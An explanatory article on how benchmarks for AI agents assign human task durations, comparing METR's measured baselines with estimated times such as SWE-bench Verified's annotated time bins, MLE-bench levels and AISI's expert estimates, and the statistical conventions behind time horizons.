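# Estimated Rather Than Measured Durations for Long Software and Research Tasks

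## What does it mean to say that a task takes a person four hours?

Researchers who evaluate AI agents (language models that use tools and work through a task on their own) often describe an agent's ability by how long a person would need to do the same work. For instance, they might report that an agent can do tasks that take a person four hours. The unit is easy to understand, and it puts weak and strong models on one scale. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California. Its tasks take a person from about a second to about 30 hours and are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

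Such a report relies on a task duration, which is the working time that a specified kind of person needs to complete a task successfully. Researchers can measure it by paying people to do the task under recorded conditions and timing them. Each timed attempt is a baseline, and the person who makes it is a baseliner. A cheaper method is to have somebody judge how long the work would take, which gives an estimated duration. Both methods produce a number of hours, so measured and estimated durations look the same in a table of results.

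### Whose four hours?

A four-hour task is one that takes four hours for a reference person, who is defined by skill and by knowledge of the project. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current results, describes its baseliners, the people METR times on tasks, as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of them from universities in the world's top 100. With better engineers as the reference, every task would be shorter.

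How long a task takes can depend more on knowledge of the project than on skill. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's method, calls this knowledge "context". Experienced employees use it, but the task description leaves it out and most outside experts lack it. In the paper's example, the maintainer of a software package can guess a bug's cause from earlier bugs, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. A contractor has to work all of that out. On a few issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. METR therefore advises reading its two-hour tasks as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks its durations probably overstate how long an expert needs for equivalent work in an ordinary job.

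The assumed person differs between benchmarks. The annotators of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source software projects, had to imagine an "engineer who has had a few hours to familiarize themselves with the codebase". *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis built on a set of machine-learning tasks, specifies a median AI researcher working without AI help, whereas METR's baseliners on one group of research tasks could use language models. People with AI help tend to finish sooner, so four hours does not mean the same thing on these two scales.

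Estimated and measured times for the same tasks can differ widely, as they did for *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial modelling tasks. A finance professional who had helped design the tasks estimated them at 8 to 16 hours, with an average of 12.5. The analysts who then did them took between 6.5 and 35 hours, with an average of more than 18. *FrontierFinance* attributes the gap partly to the estimate assuming efficient work in familiar routines, whereas the analysts had to follow someone else's rubric and also produce things like slides. Some of the gap may be misjudgement, but more careful estimation would not have removed the part that arose because the estimate and the measurement referred to different people doing somewhat different work.

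### What counts as one task, and as finished

A duration also depends on where the task begins and ends. METR counts work as a single task only if it is a coherent unit that nobody could trivially split up. By this rule, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

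A task's duration also depends on what counts as success. In HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's tasks longer than a minute, a baseliner works towards a target score that a program checks, so a stricter target would mean more hours. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, METR instead fixed the time at eight hours and measured how well baseliners could do within it. Kwa and colleagues then used that time limit as the duration of every RE-Bench task, and set the threshold for success at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

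A task's measured duration also depends on when the clock starts. METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead matters less for a four-hour task, but a baseliner may still spend a good while looking up things a regular worker would remember.

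The hardest part of the definition is how to treat failed attempts. Of 558 baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures when they calculated durations, for two reasons. First, it would have been impractical to collect enough attempts on each task to see how the chance of success rises with time. Second, many people failed for reasons that have little to do with the task. They lacked the expertise, or they gave up, sometimes because the payment scheme made it profitable to guess quickly and move on to another task. Kwa and colleagues concede that excluding failures makes the durations too short, especially for longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed.

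The alternative is to treat a failure as a censored attempt, which shows only that the task takes longer than the time spent on it. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, can use such attempts. Thomas Kwa, in a METR post on the limitations of its method, accepts that this approach would lengthen the measured durations.

### Why METR takes the geometric mean

People who succeed at the same task take different amounts of time, so METR combines their times using the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* times together and takes the *n*-th root. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the times and converting the result back into hours. The geometric mean suits these data because baseline times are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so a person is about as likely to need twice the typical time as half of it. Slow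 attempts raise the ordinary average too much, while the geometric mean stays near the median, the time that half of the successful people would beat. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts the success of AI models better than the ordinary mean does.

Suppose three baseliners finish a task in 2, 4 and 8 hours. The geometric mean of their times, the cube root of 64, is 4, so the task is recorded as a four-hour task. The ordinary mean would be about 4.7 hours. (On METR's real data, Kwa puts the difference between the two means at roughly 25 percent.) Now suppose a fourth person gives up after ten hours. Under METR's rule, the duration is still four hours. But if one assumes this person would have finished after more than ten hours, the geometric mean of all four times must be above 5 hours, since the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 8 × 10 is 5.03. The same task could therefore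 be listed as taking 4, 4.7 or more than 5 hours, depending on conventions that are rarely stated alongside the figure.

Three attempts are also a small sample. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that about 80 percent of single successful baselines fall within a factor of three of the task's true duration. If the scatter has the form the note assumes, the geometric mean of three baselines would fall within a factor of about 1.8 of it equally often. These figures cover only the scatter among successful attempts, not the bias from dropping failed ones.

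### From durations to a time horizon

The 50% time horizon is the task duration at which an AI model is predicted to succeed half the time. To find it, METR has a model attempt each task several times, records successes and failures, and fits a curve:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a given task, and t is the task's duration for a person. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and equals one half at x = 0. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula becomes p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

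A model with h = 4 hours and β = 1 has a predicted 50 percent chance of success on a four-hour task. On a one-hour task, t/h is 1/4, so p = 1/1.25, or 80 percent, which makes one hour the model's 80 percent time horizon. On a 16-hour task, t/h is 4, so p = 1/5, or 20 percent.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in human hours, though people often read it as the time for which an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Even among tasks at the 50 percent horizon, an agent's chance of success can vary from task to task. METR gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

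The fitting procedure takes the human time, t, as an input and finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. METR's formula borrows from item response theory, a set of methods for analysing exams. Those methods normally estimate a question's difficulty from the answers, but METR uses the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty, so nothing in the agents' results will correct a time that is wrong.

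Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who refitted METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe a table in which each row records an AI model, a task, a run, its outcome and the human time. The fit uses measured and guessed times in the same way. METR weights tasks by how many similar tasks the suite contains, so a guess counts as much as the mean of four careful baselines. If a model succeeds in half of its runs on tasks guessed to take four hours each, its horizon comes out near four hours. If people would really need eight, the same runs should have given a horizon near eight. The formula uses only the difference between the logarithms of the horizon and the human time, so doubling every human time doubles the horizon and leaves the predicted success rates unchanged.

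The source of t can also matter for other conclusions. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) used METR's data to ask whether an agent's risk of failing, per minute of human work, rises as a task goes on. With all tasks in the newer data release, and under a fairly long list of assumptions, the results for nine of ten leading models counted against a constant or falling risk. With only baseline-timed tasks, this was true for none of the ten. With only tasks whose durations were estimated, it was true for none of the six models that had enough data. The estimates may not be the cause, because the two groups contain different tasks and each is smaller than the full set. Zhao gives errors in the human times and the mix of tasks as possible explanations, but could not settle on either.

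### Where the guesses come from

An estimated duration can have any of these sources, and some estimates combine several:

- The task's author, or another expert in the field, names a figure, as the finance professional did for *FrontierFinance*.
- An annotator reads the task and picks a time bin, a range such as 1 to 4 hours. Somebody must then turn the bin into a single number. Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean of its two ends, which makes 1 to 4 hours into 2.
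- Somebody has already done the task in a QA run, a trial attempt to check that it works. The time is real, but nobody enforced the conditions of a baseline, and the person may have known the task unusually well.
- A researcher compares the task with similar ones for which timings exist.
- A language model reads the task and supplies the hours, as in WeirdML Time Horizons.

When METR has no usable measurement of how long a task takes, a researcher usually estimates the duration and may consult an expert or draw on QA runs and similar tasks. A measurement may be missing because METR asked nobody to do the task, no baseliner chose it, or everyone who tried it failed. The estimated tasks are therefore not a random sample, and they include some of the hardest tasks because nobody completed them. In the 2025 paper, 21 of 169 tasks had estimated durations. The later suite of 228 tasks typically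 had about four timed attempts per task, and Nguyen and Fithian put the share without a usable measurement at 29 percent.

Researchers guess durations mainly because measuring them is expensive. The baselines in the 2025 paper took 2,529 hours of mostly skilled professional work, and Kwa calls baselining "super expensive". Each attempt at a long task takes a working day or more, and it may well fail and leave no usable time. When METR (2026) released the larger suite, it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

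## How were the time bins of SWE-bench Verified assigned?

All the durations in SWE-bench Verified are estimates, and OpenAI has published them along with the form people used to make them. The benchmark consists of 500 GitHub issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent has to resolve each issue by changing the project's code, and hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that the change has not broken anything else.

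### A question about time in a check of quality

In 2024 OpenAI wanted to remove faulty issues from SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which the 500 issues come. Some issue texts were too vague to act on, and some tests rejected correct solutions because they checked for details the issue never mentioned. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers with Python experience examined 1,699 randomly chosen issues. Three developers judged each issue separately, completing 5,097 forms in total. The developers first had to pass a test built from 50 issues that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. They did not need to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to get to know each codebase.

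The annotators' main job was to judge whether each issue's text was clear and its tests were fair. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automating this kind of labelling, describes the time estimate as supplementary information that OpenAI did not use for filtering. The estimate still had some influence on the final set, because after removing the faulty issues, OpenAI kept as many issues rated above one hour as it could and drew the rest at random.

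### Annotators saw the solution first

Every annotator filled in OpenAI's form, *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*. They first had to open the pull request (the code and test changes that resolved the issue) and get to know it before reading the issue. They then rated the clarity of the issue text from 0 to 3 and gave their reasons. Next, they looked at the gold patch (the pull request's code change) and the new tests, and rated whether the tests would accept every reasonable solution. They estimated the time in the third and last part, after they had seen the solution twice.

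The question was how long an experienced software engineer, after a few hours of getting to know the codebase, would take to understand the problem, arrive at a solution and write the code. Annotators chose one of four bins, each with an example:

- less than 15 minutes, for a trivial change such as adding some assertions to a function
- 15 minutes to 1 hour, for a small change that needs a bit of thought
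- 1 to 4 hours, for substantially rewriting a function or editing several files
- more than 4 hours, for an esoteric issue that needs a lot of research and a change of over 100 lines

This wording leaves out much of the work. If a contractor spends three hours learning the codebase and then ten minutes on the repair, the task belongs in the lowest bin. The time for writing new tests does not count either, although the original developers had to write them. If an issue was too vague to solve, annotators could assume it had been clarified, which mattered mainly for issues that OpenAI later removed. OpenAI notes that the estimates assume an engineer who can find the solution, and it expects that typical engineers would fail on some of the issues. The estimates are therefore conditional on success, much like METR's measured durations, which exclude failed attempts.

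Seeing the solution first could lower annotators' time estimates. Much of the time spent fixing a bug can go into reproducing it, reading code and following wrong ideas, and a finished patch shows none of that. A five-line fix looks like a few minutes' work to someone who already knows which lines to change. But the patch also reveals work that the issue text may hide. A request that sounds simple may need changes in six files, and an annotator who read only the text would probably guess too low.

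OpenAI used the same form for everyone, so its data include no estimates from people who had not seen the patch and cannot be used to measure the size of either effect. For small repairs, the downward effect is probably stronger, because a small patch reveals little hidden work. The few attempts that Kwa and colleagues timed on issues in the lowest bin did often take well over 15 minutes.

The time annotators spent labelling is another reason to be suspicious of their time estimates. Oliva and colleagues estimate that the labelling took about 2,265 hours, or roughly 27 minutes per form. When they labelled issues from another dataset with OpenAI's criteria, they needed 20 to 40 minutes for each. If these figures are about right, annotators often spent longer judging an issue with the solution in front of them than they thought an engineer would need to solve it without the solution. Annotators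 also had to assess the tests and write explanations, but 15 minutes still looks tight for reading an issue, finding the fault and repairing it.

### How three answers became one label

For the quality questions, OpenAI took the most severe of the three answers, so a single annotator could get an issue removed. Its announcement does not give a rule for the time estimates. According to *SWE-smith* (2025), a paper on generating training tasks for coding agents, the time label was the majority answer, or the median if all three annotators disagreed. With three answers on an ordered scale, this always gives the median, because an answer shared by two annotators is also the middle one.

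Suppose one annotator chooses less than 15 minutes, another 15 minutes to 1 hour, and the third 1 to 4 hours. The issue gets the median label, "15 minutes to 1 hour". Under the rule for the quality questions, the label would have been "1 to 4 hours". (*SWE-rebench V2* (2026) mentions a label set to the maximum of three scores, but in a passage on the clarity of issues.) Using the median limits the effect of one outlying guess, but it also hides disagreement. If all three annotators had chosen "15 minutes to 1 hour", the issue would look the same in the benchmark.

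How often did they disagree? The figures that exist for OpenAI's annotators concern the other questions. Oliva and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They obtained 0.24 for the clarity of the issues (0.21 in another part of the paper) and 0.41 for the fairness of the tests from OpenAI's public annotations. They consider values below about two thirds too low to rely on. Their own team of seven researchers labelled 840 issues over seven weeks, and its weekly agreement also stayed below that level on both questions.

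Oliva and colleagues left the time estimates out of their analysis, so these low values do not show that the annotators also disagreed about time. OpenAI's announcement gives no agreement figure for the time estimates, but anyone could calculate one from the individual annotations, which are public. The closest substitute comes from *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), which introduced a related benchmark of JavaScript issues with images. Its authors sorted 100 of those issues into the same four bins after seeing the gold patches. Their agreement on difficulty was 0.78 on a similar measure, Fleiss' kappa.

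That is high, but a few colleagues who built a dataset together are likely to agree with each other more than 93 hired developers would. High agreement would also not make the time estimates accurate, because three people who look at the same short patch can easily choose the same bin and all underestimate how long it takes to find the fault.

### Where the long issues went

The table shows how the issues are distributed across the bins. The shares for all annotated issues come from *SWE-bench Multimodal*, the counts for the final benchmark from *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), and the patch sizes from *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI.

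| Time bin | Share of the 1,699 annotated issues | Issues in SWE-bench Verified | Average lines changed in the gold patch (Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 15 minutes | 24.5% | 194 (38.8%) | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 261 (52.2%) | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 42 (8.4%) | 50 |
| More than 4 hours | 2.8% | 3 (0.6%) | not reported |

OpenAI gives a slightly different count, with 196 issues in the lowest bin and 45 above one hour. The 45 matches the table (42 plus 3), but OpenAI's figures leave 259 issues for the second bin instead of 261, so the counts differ only in where they place two issues. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from a company that evaluates models, also lists 194 and 261, as do two other analyses of the dataset from 2026. This makes 194 the safer number for the published labels. OpenAI does not explain its 196, which may be a slip or reflect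 an earlier version of the labels. Both 194 and 196 round to 39 percent of the issues.

The difference between the two middle columns of the table is more important. More than a fifth of the annotated issues were rated above one hour, but fewer than a tenth of the issues in the final benchmark were, even though OpenAI tried to keep the long ones. Of about 48 issues rated above four hours, 3 remained.

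The published percentages allow a rough calculation of how this happened. The quality check removed 68.3 percent of the 1,699 issues, which leaves about 539. If OpenAI kept every issue that passed the check and was estimated to take more than an hour, 45 of about 377 such long issues passed, or 12 percent. The other roughly 494 passing issues came from about 1,322 shorter ones, a pass rate of 37 percent. Long issues were thus about a third as likely to pass as shorter ones.

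The original collection also favoured short work. SWE-bench includes only pull requests that the projects accepted and that changed the tests, and Brand and Denain argue that this selects for small, isolated bugs. They add that the human check removed unclear issues that an engineer with more context might have solved. Much long work in real projects probably starts out unclear, so the rarity of long tasks in the benchmark is weak evidence that they are rare in those projects.

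Many of the surviving long issues may still have unfair tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), which looks for tests that demand more than the issue text specifies, flags 13 percent of the issues in the lowest bin, 25 percent in the next, and 58 percent of the 45 issues above one hour. This complicates a common argument for the bins, which is that agents do worse on issues with longer estimates. Over all issues, the average success rate of 30 leading submissions drops from about 86 percent in the lowest bin to about 38 percent above one hour. Among issues without a flag it drops only from 93 to 68 percent. So about half of the apparent effect of length goes away once one sets aside issues whose tests may be unfair. (The comparison above one hour rests on just 19 unflagged issues.)

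### Why patch size does not confirm the hours

Brand and Denain observe that the time estimates correlate well with the amount of code in the gold patch. The average patch has 5 changed lines in the lowest bin, 14 in the second and 50 in the third. Because the lines were counted rather than guessed, this might seem to be independent evidence for the estimates.

But the annotators could see the gold patch when they chose a bin, and two of the form's examples describe the amount of code directly. The example for the highest bin is an issue that needs more than 100 changed lines, and the one for the third bin involves editing several files. Annotators who followed these examples would have put larger patches into longer bins even if patch size had no connection with working time. The correlation between patch size and bin shows that they used the scale consistently. It would be stronger evidence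 that the bins reflect working time if they had made their estimates without seeing the patch.

Even a completely independent correlation could support only the order of the bins. If every issue took three times as long as its annotators believed, the same issues would still be in the same bins, with the same averages of 5, 14 and 50 lines, and the correlation would be just as strong. Finding out whether issues labeled "less than 15 minutes" take 10 minutes or 30 requires timing people as they work on them.

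Averages also hide the cases where patch size is the worst guide to how long a task takes. A developer may spend a day finding a bug that takes one line to fix, or a few minutes on a mechanical renaming that changes hundreds of lines.

### Turning the bins into hours

Kwa and colleagues assign each bin the geometric mean of its bounds, which is 30 minutes for the second bin. They therefore count more than half of the benchmark's tasks as 30 minutes long, although the annotators estimated only that these tasks would take between 15 minutes and 1 hour.

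The lowest and highest bins have only one boundary each, so a researcher has to supply the other. For the highest bin, which starts at 4 hours, Kwa and colleagues chose an upper limit of 16 hours. The three issues in that bin therefore count as eight-hour tasks, since the geometric mean of 4 and 16 is 8. With a limit of 40 hours, they would count as nearly 13 hours each. Kwa and colleagues note that three issues hardly affect their results.

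The lower limit of the lowest bin affects many more issues. The value assigned to that bin is 3.9 minutes, which corresponds to a range from 1 to 15 minutes. Assuming that even a trivial repair takes at least 5 minutes raises the value to 8.7 minutes and more than doubles the estimated durations of 194 issues, even though the annotators' answers stay the same.

### What people still use the bins for

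OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, but other researchers still use its time bins. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists the bin of each of the 40 issues used to test its methods. Vals AI reports success rates by bin for 88 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 84 percent of the issues in the lowest bin, 65 percent in the second and 26 percent in the third. The differences are much smaller for the best systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 98, 97 and 90 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 did slightly better on the 1-to-4-hour issues than on the short ones. Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum.

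Results for the highest bin, above four hours, mean very little because it has only three issues, so a single run can score only 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. *BenchChecker* (2026), a method for assessing how far such benchmarks deserve trust, reduces the 500 issues to 174 for one leading submission and keeps only one of the three longest. The submission's score in that bin falls from one out of three to zero out of one. The random sample of 100 issues examined in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* contains none above four hours.

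*DARE* (Lee, Jung and Nam, 2026) defines an issue's difficulty without human time, as the share of agents that fail on it. The researchers had results for all 500 issues from 125 agent configurations. Earlier and later submissions ranked the issues in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means identical order). This measure ranks the issues by how hard they are for agents, and nobody has to guess how long an engineer would take. However, the failure rates fall as agents improve, and they do not show how many hours of human work an issue represents.

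## How do other benchmarks assign durations without timing people?

Some benchmarks reuse the four time bins of SWE-bench Verified with new annotators. Others ask task writers or experts in the field to assign a level or estimate the number of hours. Few have compared the results with how long people actually take.

### The same bins with other annotators

*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), from ByteDance, extends the SWE-bench approach from Python to seven other programming languages, with 1,632 GitHub issues. ByteDance outsourced the annotation to 68 people, each with at least two years' experience in the relevant language, and gave them an hour of training. The annotators followed OpenAI's guidelines for SWE-bench Verified, so they probably saw the gold patch when they estimated the time. Two annotators labelled each issue separately, then agreed on one label through cross-review.

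ByteDance also had a team of 14 experienced engineers write reference answers, and required the annotations for each language to be at least 80 percent accurate. An engineer's answer is a reasonable standard for questions such as whether an issue's text is clear, but an engineer's answer about how long a task takes is still a guess.

*Multi-SWE-bench* merges the two highest bins, so its "hard" issues are all those rated at an hour or more. These 608 issues make up 37 percent of the benchmark, compared with 9 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Annotators rated 68 percent of the JavaScript issues as hard, but only 29 percent of the issues in TypeScript, a closely related language. Yet the gold patches for the hard JavaScript issues change 92 lines on average, compared with 807 for the hard TypeScript issues. One project, Svelte, supplies 272 of the 356 JavaScript issues. Its bugs may take long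 to find, or the JavaScript annotators may have given longer estimates for similar work than the TypeScript annotators did, and only timed attempts could separate these explanations.

The annotators do at least seem to have done more than convert lines into minutes. Rust issues in the lowest time bin have larger patches on average (319 lines) than those in the second bin (114 lines), although a few enormous patches could produce such an average. *Multi-SWE-bench* attributes the difference to repetitive changes, which are long but quick to make, and counts it as an advantage of judging time instead of counting lines.

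*SWE-bench Multimodal* applied the bins to only 100 of its issues, partly because judging an issue takes so long and partly because annotators' answers might vary. Of those 100 issues, 44 percent landed above one hour, twice the share among the 1,699 issues that OpenAI's annotators judged. Its issues may well be longer, but different people did the judging, so the two shares are not strictly comparable. (At the cheap end, *SWE-smith* has a trained model pick the bin.)

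### Hours to a "sensible solution"

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives AI agents tasks made from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the machine-learning model that scores best on a given dataset. The OpenAI researchers estimated how long an experienced machine-learning engineer would need to produce a "sensible solution" to each competition. They used these estimates to rate 22 competitions as low complexity (less than 2 hours), 38 as medium (2 to 10 hours) and 15 as high (more than 10 hours).

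However, the benchmark counts an agent as successful only if its score would have won a medal, which is harder than producing a sensible solution. In a competition with 1,000 or more teams, a medal requires finishing in the top tenth. An engineer might have a sensible solution after two hours and need days of further work to reach a medal. Plotting medal rates against these levels therefore combines the time for an easier goal with the success rate for a harder one, which understates how much work the agents' medals would take a person.

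The estimates also leave out the time it takes to train models. That is reasonable for counting working hours, since an engineer can do something else while a model trains. But the 24 hours that Chan and colleagues allow an agent for each competition include training, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Other researchers tend to omit these qualifications when they describe the benchmark. *MLEvolve* (2026) calls the low-complexity tasks "solvable by experienced engineers in under 2 hours". *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) calls them solvable "by a human" in that time, without specifying an experienced engineer. Neither description mentions that the hours are estimates, that they exclude training time, or that they refer to a sensible solution. A reader of either paper could easily suppose that somebody had timed people on these competitions.

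### Estimates that come with the task

In Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer, each task's author also writes the file that describes it. Terminal-Bench's *Tasks*, the official guide for contributors, calls for a difficulty label of easy, medium or hard. *Terminal-Bench Task Design*, documentation from outside the project, shows a version of the file with separate fields for the time an expert would need and the time a junior would need. It gives an expert time of one minute for its example task, creating a file that contains "Hello, world!". Authors must also supply a working solution, so an author who fills in the time fields already knows which commands solve the task.

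Terminal-Bench also publishes a number of hours, but it is a time limit for the agent and is not an estimate of human working time. In version 4.0, the limit is eight hours for every task, short or long. Terminal-Bench set it high so that leading models would rarely reach it. For version 3.0, Terminal-Bench asked contributors for longer work and suggested "multi-day" tasks as one way to make the benchmark harder, but that request does not show how long the accepted tasks would take a person.

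GDPWorks includes estimated durations in hours for 83 tasks from professional occupations, such as environmental scientist and purchasing manager. The data company Snorkel AI created the tasks for *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a paper about the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy. The median estimate for an expert working without AI is 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 hours for the 220 public tasks of GDPval, a similar benchmark from OpenAI. A typical GDPWorks task comes with six reference files, compared with one for GDPval. This is consistent with the longer estimates, but the extra files could also make tasks look longer than they are.

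GDPWorks includes finished work by experts, with and without AI help, so people evidently did the tasks. But *Joules-to-GDP* describes the hours assigned to them as expected effort. Without a record of how long the experts worked and under what conditions, those hours are estimates rather than baselines.

### Expert estimates for cybersecurity tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks in its main cybersecurity suite and used expert estimates for the rest. The tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained test systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which describes this method, warns that the estimates "could be over- or underestimates".

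The longest tasks are measured least. Only six tasks in the suite have durations of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours, and AISI has only a few baselines for them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text the models could process. The suite therefore cannot show how long a task must be before these models start to fail.

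By February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80 percent time horizon of leading models on this suite had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. To check how much this estimate depends on any single model, AISI left out each one in turn and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check could not reveal errors in the human times, which stay the same whichever model is left out.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many connected steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take humans 20 hours, an average of 37.5 minutes per step. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* does not state how this estimate was derived, who made it, how skilled the imagined attackers are, or whether anyone had tried the range. The estimate might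 leave out the time people spend between steps working out what to do next if AISI added up times for the individual steps, but it might include that time if an expert judged the attack as a whole.

The 20-hour figure became more important once models began completing the range. Mythos Preview was the first to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of it succeeded in 6 of 10. AISI leaves the ranges out of its time horizons because it has only two of them. One task with an unexplained duration is not enough to show that the model has a 50% time horizon of about 20 hours, however often the model completes it.

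### How METR filled in missing human times

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined whether time horizons were growing in other fields as they were in software. It used existing benchmarks and published scores instead of new experiments. Many of the benchmarks had no human times, so METR had to find a substitute for the missing times in each.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Source of the human times |
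|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | software issues | OpenAI's time annotations |
| GPQA Diamond | difficult science questions | mean of two experts' time annotations, supplied with the benchmark |
| MATH | contest mathematics | Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 questions |
| Mock AIME | a school mathematics exam | assumed division of the exam's 180 minutes |
| LiveCodeBench | programming puzzles | Kwa's approximate times on similar puzzles |
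| OSWorld | using a computer through its screen | length of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | using websites | recorded human attempts |
| RLBench | controlling a robot | length of the demonstrations |
| Video-MME | questions about videos | length of the video |
| Tesla FSD | self-driving | distance driven, at an assumed 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways |

METR marked the quality of each benchmark's human data with one of three symbols. The best meant that people had attempted every task, the middle one meant approximate annotations or human data for a random sample of tasks, and the worst meant that all durations were estimates. The symbols don't show who attempted the tasks. Kwa's times on MATH, for example, were measured, but they come from one person, who had taken olympiad-level exams three times at school. Someone with less practice would have taken longer.

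The exam shows how much can depend on assumptions. It has 15 questions, and METR assumed that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest, with the rest spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. To fill 180 minutes, the shortest question must then take nearly 5 minutes and the longest about 24. METR also adjusted for failure. If an attempt takes *t* minutes and a share *p* of people succeed, then the expected time until somebody succeeds is

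t / p

because it takes 1/p attempts on average. METR put the chance of success at 98 percent for the first question and 10 percent for the last. The first question therefore stays at about 5 minutes, but the last rises from 24 minutes to about 4 hours, which is longer than the whole exam. The gap between the two grows from fivefold to almost fiftyfold.

METR made the same kind of adjustment for MATH and OSWorld. On OSWorld, where people succeed 72 percent of the time, it lengthened every task by 38 percent. For its own suite, METR continued to leave out failed attempts, and it acknowledges that this may make the suite's horizons too short compared with those in the other fields.

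For LiveCodeBench, Kwa used the typical times he had needed for such puzzles while preparing for job interviews: 8 minutes for easy ones, 20 for medium and 40 for hard. He assumed that times within each level ranged from half to twice the typical value. One reason to doubt these estimates is that models' success fell much more steeply with task length than on METR's own suite. For the true slopes to be equal, hard puzzles would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones, rather than the estimated 5 times. METR thinks that unlikely and suspects that hard puzzles are harder in ways other than length. But it says it is not particularly confident in the times, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

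METR used models' scores to reject durations that barely predicted whether models succeeded. On Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67 percent for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A person can skip through a video to find the answer, so its length is a poor guide to the work involved. METR left the benchmark out of its main analysis. It also found that the price of a freelance programming job, another possible stand-in for duration, did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 model succeeded.

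For benchmarks that had only an overall score for each model, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, about 0.6, and found the horizon that would produce the observed score given the assumed task lengths. When METR tested this shortcut on its own tasks, the horizons were within a factor of two of those from the usual method. That test used mostly measured human times, so it supports the shortcut but not the durations METR assigned to tasks in other benchmarks.

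Models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, mathematics and science questions, and horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to use a computer through its screen or a browser. That gap would remain even if some of the estimated human times were wrong by a factor of two or three, but the order of software, mathematics and science could easily change. METR describes each individual result as noisy and the trends as fairly sensitive to the assumed task lengths.

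### What each design gains and loses

The table compares the main designs, with LiveCodeBench as an example of METR's assignments.

| Tasks | Who judged the time | Reference person | Scale | What they had in view | Timed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-SWE-bench | two outsourced annotators per issue | as on OpenAI's form, an engineer with a few hours in the codebase | four bins, merged into three levels | probably the issue and the gold patch | none reported |
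| MLE-bench | the benchmark's authors | experienced machine-learning engineer | three levels | the competition's materials | none reported |
| Terminal-Bench | probably the task's author | an expert and a junior | minutes | the task and its solution | none reported |
| GDPWorks | supplied with the dataset | expert without AI | hours | not stated | none reported |
| AISI's main cyber suite | experts | cybersecurity expert | a time for each task | not stated | over a third of tasks |
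| "The Last Ones" | AISI | "humans" | one figure, 20 hours | not stated | none reported |
| LiveCodeBench, in METR's study | Kwa | Kwa himself | typical time with a range | memory of similar puzzles | his own approximate times |

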